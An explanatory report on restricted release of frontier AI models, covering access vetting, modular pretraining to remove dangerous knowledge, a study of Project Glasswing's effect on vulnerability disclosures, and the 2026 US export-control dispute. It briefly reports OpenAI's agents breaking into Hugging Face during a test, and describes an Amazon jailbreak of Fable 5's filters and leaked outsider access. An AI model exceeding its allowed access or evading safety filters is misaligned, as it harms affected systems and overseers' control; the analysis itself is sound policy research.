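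The misuse argument for restricted release still holds after a few leaks if they are small and the developer closes them quickly. Leasing helps because the forum's members never had the weights and Anthropic could cut off their access. But two weeks is a long time for outsiders to have access to a model that can carry out a 20-hour network attack by itself, and it was only luck that this group had other interests. Criminals would have had more reason to keep their access secret, so the leaks that reach the press are probably the less harmful ones.

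### Who is asking, and for what

Keeping impostors out does not stop genuine customers who are dishonest. OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that is hard to judge from its wording, since it could come from a developer about to repair the code or a thief who has stolen it. Both companies try to solve this role problem by checking who is asking.

Identity checks work mainly as a deterrent, because a passport shows who an applicant is but not what they will do later. Evidence of past work adds some reassurance about motives. Neither helps much against a respectable employee secretly working for someone else, or against a firm whose government orders it to share its access, which is presumably why Anthropic considers the risk of compulsion. The same checks can also turn away honest people who lack the right papers, such as the founders of a six-month-old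 testing firm.

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls. This seems sensible, because a laboratory with a working safety committee supervises what its scientists do with the model's answers. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), but researchers can now apply. Anthropic's security and biology programmes are separate, so a customer approved for security work is still subject to its biology filters.

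### Removing the knowledge instead

Filters leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Giving each group of customers a model that never learned what they don't need would be sturdier, but training a separate model for every group costs too much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get a similar result from one training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

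A method called GRAM adds small removable modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. During training, the main network and the virology module process virology text together. This text always adjusts the module but adjusts the main network only some of the time (half the time in the experiment with real scientific text), so knowledge specific to virology tends to collect in the module. When the text is general, the main network learns from it, and occasionally a randomly chosen module runs alongside so that the main network works well with or without it. After training, the developer switches on only the modules that a customer is approved for.

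Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it did equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it matches that model 60% of the way through training. In a first test, a small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained without the unwanted stories. On one topic it was supposed to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the separate models.

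The researchers then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The results again came close to those of the separate models. Further training on a removed subject restored less of the knowledge than it did in a model whose developers had tried to erase it after training. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more of the removed abilities, while the retained abilities declined only slightly. Training for five groups of customers took one run instead of five, and so a fifth of the computing.

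The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest model tested had about 2,000 times fewer parameters than the 10 trillion that outsiders guess for Mythos 5. The attack that tested whether the knowledge was gone used only about half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Since leaseholders can't retrain the model, such an attack matters mostly if the weights leak. A thief who copied the whole file would probably get the modules too.

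The method may also suit biology better than hacking. Virology consists largely of facts that appear in identifiable papers. According to Anthropic, hacking skill comes with a general understanding of code, which no developer would remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Removing the papers on cybersecurity might therefore leave most of the skill intact. GRAM doesn't solve the role problem either, because someone still has to decide which customers get which modules. But it would make jailbreaking the public version much less useful.

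### From approval to use

Approval does not give a customer immediate access to the model. In most Anthropic products, an administrator must first assign the special access to particular users or workspaces, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic requires, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme there.

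Universities can have a longer wait. In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined ten programmes that give academic or non-profit researchers AI models, credits or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted, and seven did not report whether anyone used it. Five to seven, depending on how one reads the terms, did not say who was responsible for how the access was used. Eight or nine left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further permission from their university. Only one of the ten, Anthropic's life sciences programme, vets customers for a less restricted model, so the findings apply mainly to ordinary research access.

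Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements in the application rules but found only three. The counts came from two AI-assisted readings, which agreed only modestly on the less clear-cut ones. The delay came after Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace and, as university policy required, asked the IT department whether students could use it with public scientific data. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received an automatic ticket but no substantive reply. One unanswered ticket proves little about universities in general, and 18 days isn't unusual for a large bureaucracy.

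Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that lead to a first use and how long that takes. The security programmes could do so fairly easily, since every request passes through the developer's or a cloud partner's servers. So far OpenAI has reported "thousands" of professionals in Daybreak, but not how many use the looser safeguards or were refused the tier they asked for.

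## What early access did: the evidence from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is easier to judge from outside than most access programmes because software flaws leave a public record. A published flaw normally gets an entry in CVE, an international list that gives the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. Other lists track which flaws attackers have used. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London combined these records in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) to estimate how early access to Mythos Preview affected the firms that had it, the independent researchers who search those firms' code, and attackers.

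### A natural experiment

Mosk started from all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The thirteen firms counted as having access are the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May.

Because AI tools were improving for everybody, Mosk needed to compare the change in these firms after April with the change in firms that make similar products but could not get the model. Chinese firms qualify, since Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China both at the launch and when it expanded the project in June. The main comparison group has 267 of them, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of routers. Anthropic bars Russian firms as well, but the nine in the data published only ten flaws in the period, so adding them does not change the results. A second group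 has 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but any of them might have joined in June, so Mosk uses them only up to the end of May.

If a firm publishes N flaws in a month, the model is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect controls for changes common to all firms. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it got the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access. That extra growth is the effect of the model only if disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups without it.

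### More flaws, and more serious ones

Between October 2025 and September 2026, β was 0.784, so firms with access published about 120% more flaws (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2) than if they had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 more per firm per month, compared with an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws, those that score above the median for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%, or 23 per firm per month. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also doubled, so the increase was not limited to memory errors, which are easier for AI to find because a crash confirms them.

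Most of the increase seems to be new discoveries rather than firms clearing a backlog of flaws they already knew about. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

It is less clear how many of these finds came from Mythos Preview. The firms' own security teams found about 4 published flaws per firm per month before they had access and 32 after, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. That increase is only a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54 a month, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but most presumably used public models.

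Partners reported large gains from using the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May. Palo Alto Networks said that models of this kind did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview found less in curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data. It gave the maintainers five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and that one was minor.

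*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts the curl case. It concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws is uncertain because Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits. A firm that spends far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any good model. Mosk's study can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra spending, so its results are best read as the combined effect of the model, credits and attention.

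### How well the comparison holds

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison. The table converts Mosk's estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Extra disclosures at firms with access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| The same, using raw counts, so that the biggest publishers weigh more | 211% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
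| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

Anthropic chose as partners some of the world's largest software makers, which have big security teams and would have adopted AI tools early anyway. The pretend launch partly answers this concern by showing that these firms were not already pulling away from Chinese ones a year earlier. But they could still have begun to do so in early 2026 for other reasons. Chinese firms were also barred from Opus 4.6, which went on sale that February. Once Mosk allows for this, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview halves, and the estimated effect of Opus 4.6 is about 57%. Part of that second effect may be due to Mythos Preview, which partners were already using in March.

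The 40% figure comes from the more similar firms, but it covers only the first two months, when the gap with Chinese firms was also still small. At least one of the 26 firms also had the model. Anthropic's May report names Cloudflare as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. It was presumably one of the 40 or so unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April. If others among the 26 also had access, 40% is an underestimate. Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May, probably because the bugs were in systems it runs itself, so counts of disclosures also miss some of the bugs found with the model.

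Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. This would distort the results only if the rules or their enforcement had changed around April. Mosk finds no sign of that, since Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46). However, VulDB, an independent body that assigns many of the identifiers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April and 18 in July before recovering in August. This drop probably exaggerates the Glasswing firms' lead in those months.

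The rise in disclosures extended far beyond Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026) tracks 21 large software makers and open-source projects, which published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Across all publishers, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 2,926 such flaws in March, 2,561 in April and 8,491 in October. Most of the growth came after June, when strong models were on general sale. Early access put the partners a few months ahead of everyone else.

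### From found to fixed

Mosk found no sign that firms took longer to fix flaws as their number grew. One test used dates recorded by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors. Glasswing vendors showed no slowdown relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which pass fixes on to users, still shipped them in a median of one day.

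Both tests leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and disclosed yet, and there may be many. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms, and at that pace 10,000 disclosures would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because more organisations contributed to the larger figure and some of the flaws they found will never get a CVE. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had patched.

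Anthropic does publish such counts for its own search of open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list that copied them from the dashboard. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
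|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix, Anthropic missed some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, three fifths of those early reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. Over that time, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23.

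People are the bottleneck at several stages. Six outside security firms check candidates for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376, a sixth of all candidates, and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, or bugs that maintainers would not fix. Others are real flaws that the maintainers don't know about because nobody has had time to write the report. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without an independent check, sometimes because maintainers asked for that.

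Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is sceptical of these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's own reviewers had confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of the flaws they had checked by May. If partners also relied on the model's ratings, about 6,000 of the 10,000 would keep that rating after review, which is still a lot for one month. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding many duplicate reports (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

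The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it on the details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws. On the same day as its May report, it began publishing cryptographic fingerprints of the findings it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the record.

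Maintainers describe the same overload, though Glasswing is only one cause of it. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026), the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many reports were duplicates. The same month, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, said in a post quoted by the forum user usef- that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. These reports were good. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that invented ones have practically stopped since the spring, but that a project that cares about its reputation cannot ignore real ones. Evaluating a single report can take hours or days, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven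 shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a publicly available model. This fits Mosk's finding that large vendors kept up, and suggests that the benefits of early access went mostly to firms that could pay staff to use it.

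### Outside bug hunters

Many large vendors run bug bounties, which pay independent researchers for valid reports of flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one find in 2024, and measured how much of their work that year was on Glasswing firms' code. Compared with researchers who had never worked on that code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Both groups were equally likely to be active in a given month.

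Mosk interprets this as people moving away from code that the vendors now searched themselves. If so, some of the benefit of early access spread to firms without it. The drop is small per person, though, at about one flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on Glasswing firms' code. Their finds there had already been drifting down during 2025, and Mosk concedes that part of the drop may continue that trend.

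Specialists may have lost out to other outsiders with public AI tools rather than to the vendors. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled over the same period, and finds by newcomers quadrupled. If the competition came from other outsiders, specialists would have moved even without Glasswing.

Bounty programmes were already under strain for the same reason. Stenberg closed curl's programme in January 2026, after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software, because researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). By May it was paying much less for earlier reports, and the reward for a critical flaw had fallen from $9,250 to $2,257 (Lyons, 2026, *HackerOne takes an axe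 to its bug bounty rewards*).

Large companies responded in different ways. Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record total of more than $20 million in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 researchers the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Apple limited how many reports one person can file. Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and is steering researchers towards complex flaws that AI still struggles with (ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026)). Mosk counts credited flaws, not income, so researchers could have found as many flaws as before while earning less for each one.

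### Whether attackers lost anything

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. That is a large drop, but it could happen without anyone preventing an attack.

If attackers use 14 of a firm's 1,000 published flaws, the share used is 1.4%. If the firm then publishes another 1,000 that no attacker knew about, and attackers carry on as before, the share drops to 14 of 2,000, or 0.7%. By the same arithmetic, Mosk's estimates imply a fall of 0.8 percentage points if disclosures rose to 2.2 times their old level, and 1.0 points if they rose to 3.1 times, the estimate from raw counts. The measured fall lies between the two, so dilution by the extra disclosures can account for all of it.

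Mosk recognises the problem and also estimates the number of exploited flaws, using the large non-Chinese firms because few attacks on Chinese products come to light quickly. The number did not change significantly. The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. Mosk concludes that the lower share of exploited flaws "reflects dilution".

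The same applies to zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers were already using when they became public. The chance that a published flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the others. But vendors disclose many zero-days because someone noticed an attack, while scanning code can find flaws without one, so adding thousands of flaws found by scanning lowers the share almost automatically. The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed exploits for most of these before April, so any real reduction should appear later and would be hard to detect in such small numbers.

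Mosk nevertheless writes in the abstract that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This accurately describes the order of events, but it does not mean that attacks were prevented, because attackers might never have found those flaws.

The evidence still supports a weaker but useful conclusion, that publishing many more flaws did not cause a visible surge in attacks. The new flaws scored as high as the old ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. Public exploit code for the firms' products also increased by about two thirds, so attackers had more code available, but they may have lacked the capacity to use it.

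Even this is uncertain, because the count of exploited flaws covers only those published up to May, before the largest wave of disclosures. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. That holds for flaws exploited within three months, where the 95% interval runs from 68% fewer to 38% more, but not for flaws exploited within one month, where the upper end is about 2.6 times the earlier number.

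Figures for all software show a similar pattern. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the two previous years, although publishers had disclosed 45% more flaws than in the preceding six months (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). VulnCheck's catalogue is also one of Mosk's sources, so this support is not fully independent. The security company Recorded Future counted 215 actively exploited flaws in the same half-year, up 34% on the year before, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). Disclosures rose 48% over that period by Epoch AI's totals, so the share of flaws exploited still fell, although the number rose on Recorded Future's count.

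By the end of June, Garrity had confirmed attacks on only one of the 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's search. It was a critical flaw in the publishing system Ghost. A fix protects only the people who install it, and neither Mosk nor Anthropic can see how many have. Users may also have less time to install fixes than they used to. Among the flaws that Garrity recorded as newly exploited, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

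## When a government decides who gets access

Anthropic picked the firms that got a head start through Project Glasswing. From June 2026, the US government also influenced who could use the strongest American models, mostly without a law written for that purpose.

| Date (2026) | What the government did | Legal instrument | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Objected to more customers for Mythos Preview | None known | Anthropic added about 150 organisations a month later |
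| 2 June | Planned a review of models before release | Executive order | No immediate change |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted some partners from the licence for Mythos 5 | Second letter to Anthropic | Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations |
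| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | OpenAI opened it to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Lifted the licence requirement | Commerce Department decision | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| 7 July | Dropped its request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | General sale on 9 July |

### The executive order

The first known intervention was informal. In early May, officials reportedly objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more companies, citing computing power. Anthropic gave the new organisations access anyway on 2 June, the same day President Donald Trump signed an executive order.

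The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers in the same 60 days. Participating developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

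Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the 30 days as coming before a public release, but the order's wording puts them before even a restricted one. If the framework had existed in April and Anthropic had joined it, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before any Glasswing partner did and helped choose the partners.

The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing began without any such organisations.

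Developers can decline to join the framework, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, warns that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". The label itself imposes no duty, but a developer would find it awkward to withhold a model that the NSA had officially classed as a powerful hacking tool.

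Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It immediately needed a licence to provide its Fable or Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The government did not publish the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes its legal grounds.

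Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual draft rule and public comment. It cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for extending these powers to a rule covering all foreigners worldwide.

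The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners who use software on an American server are not receiving an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have that authority.

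Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still thought the government had a plausible case. As Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains, the strength of the case depends on what exactly the government was controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a leased model never leave the developer's servers, so this control would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers who could fix the problem.
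- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Harmless answers would not.
- **All use of the model.** The government could defend this only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

The legality of a total ban therefore depended largely on how good the filters were, which was also what the two sides disagreed about.

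Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June, House members from both parties wrote to demand its legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The government lifted the controls 12 days later, which probably removed most of the reason to pursue the lawsuit. Unless a court rules on the department's reading of the law, the department can try it again.

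### Why a rule about nationality shut the models down everywhere

Anthropic might have been able to block internet addresses outside the United States that evening, but the directive also covered foreign nationals living in the country. The order took effect at once, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A developer usually knows an individual customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. It knows even less about the people behind a business account. When a bank's software sends a request with the bank's API key, the developer can see that the request came from the bank, but not which employee made it or what citizenship that employee holds. The identity checks for security professionals cover only a small share of customers.

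An imperfect filter would not have solved the problem either. If Fable 5 had 100 million users, half of them foreign, a check that caught 99% of the foreign users would still have let through 500,000 people, and serving any of them could have breached export law. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", so the real number could have been higher. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

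The government's second letter, on 26 June, avoided the difficulty by approving organisations instead of individuals. It exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos 5, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to obey a future order without a worldwide shutdown, and so easier for a government to issue one.

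### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Rozenshtein relays the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

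Anthropic disputed both the danger and the government's response that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other models on sale could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, nobody could release a new model.

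Its later account was more detailed and slightly less favourable. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws.

If these tests are right, foreigners could get everything the directive denied them from another company the same evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though, and getting past a filter once may mean that someone could get further. Anthropic replied that the filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, while a universal one would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Government agencies, outside firms and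 Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

No agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability and low on the range of attacks it works for.

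Outsiders have only part of the government's evidence. According to Tech Policy Press, at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. The same article mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. If the report is true, the fault in the filters was only part of the government's reason for acting, and tests of what other models can do would not address the larger worry.

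Politics may also have played a part. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. Both facts make it harder to see the directive as a neutral judgement about risk, though officials could have held both a grudge and a sincere concern.

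### The terms of the return

For four days, customers could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, but not Fable 5, which was safer because it had filters. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. This was consistent with restricted release, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5 and no longer trusted filters to make up for not knowing who was using Fable 5.

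The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day after 19 days off the market. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in return to watch for security weaknesses and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and inform the government of any malicious activity.

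Anthropic's own, longer list of commitments includes giving government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. If the technique was harmless, as Anthropic believed, its customers were putting up with extra false alarms for the sake of a political settlement.

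None of the published commitments gives the government a veto. But Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on when the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could use Mythos 5, even though the licence requirement had ended. This consultation has since become part of Anthropic's standing access programme, in which the US government helps review applicants for the top tier.

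### A preview by request

On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to a small group of partners at the government's request rather than under a directive. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI's public account was milder, saying that the company shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI added that it did not want this process to become the "long-term default".

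The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The executive order had given CAISI no role, although the centre had been testing models for the government since the Biden administration. OpenAI then announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company had planned two more weeks of safety testing by people before the launch, so the government's request may have delayed the release only slightly.

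When Axios' *Scoop* reported in July that the administration had approved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This seems legally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could have ignored the request. The official also argued that the June order bars any compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department had imposed a licence on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

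OpenAI had just watched the government force its main competitor's newest model off the market, which gave it good reason to grant the government's request even though the law allowed it to refuse. It could not predict the consequences of refusing, because the government had published no criteria for using its export powers.

### The framework nobody can read

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It showed the document to selected companies on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported that it had no plans to publish it. Those who saw the document could not scan or photograph the pages and have since had to rely on memory.

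The known details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. This could hold back developers' own research, which relies on their newest models. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

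Open-weight models are exempt, so the government reviews only releases that the developer can later withdraw. A practical reason for the exemption is that the strongest downloadable models are Chinese and their developers would not submit them to the NSA. But it also means an American company could avoid the review by publishing its weights.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that companies still did not know how to start the process or who would examine their models. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that summer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still secret. The tests are also classified under the executive order, so a developer can fail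 a standard that its competitors and customers cannot see.

This secrecy makes it hard to tell which of the autumn's models went through review. The best evidence is a late-September Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The report concerned Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, which went on sale on 22 September. If the policy continued, it would also have applied to Google's Gemini 4 and to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November, but the public learns of a review only when a company or an official mentions it.

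### What legislators have done

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary argues that this leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions" such as the June letter. After the Hugging Face break-in, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). By September, Congress had not passed a law on how companies should report AI incidents. Some states have reporting laws, but Axios notes that they would not have covered the break-in.

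The European Union's AI Act goes further on reporting by requiring providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. But this doesn't help a European company that loses access to a model because of an American order, since the Act governs what developers do in Europe and can't make the US government allow them to sell there.

### Customers and testers abroad

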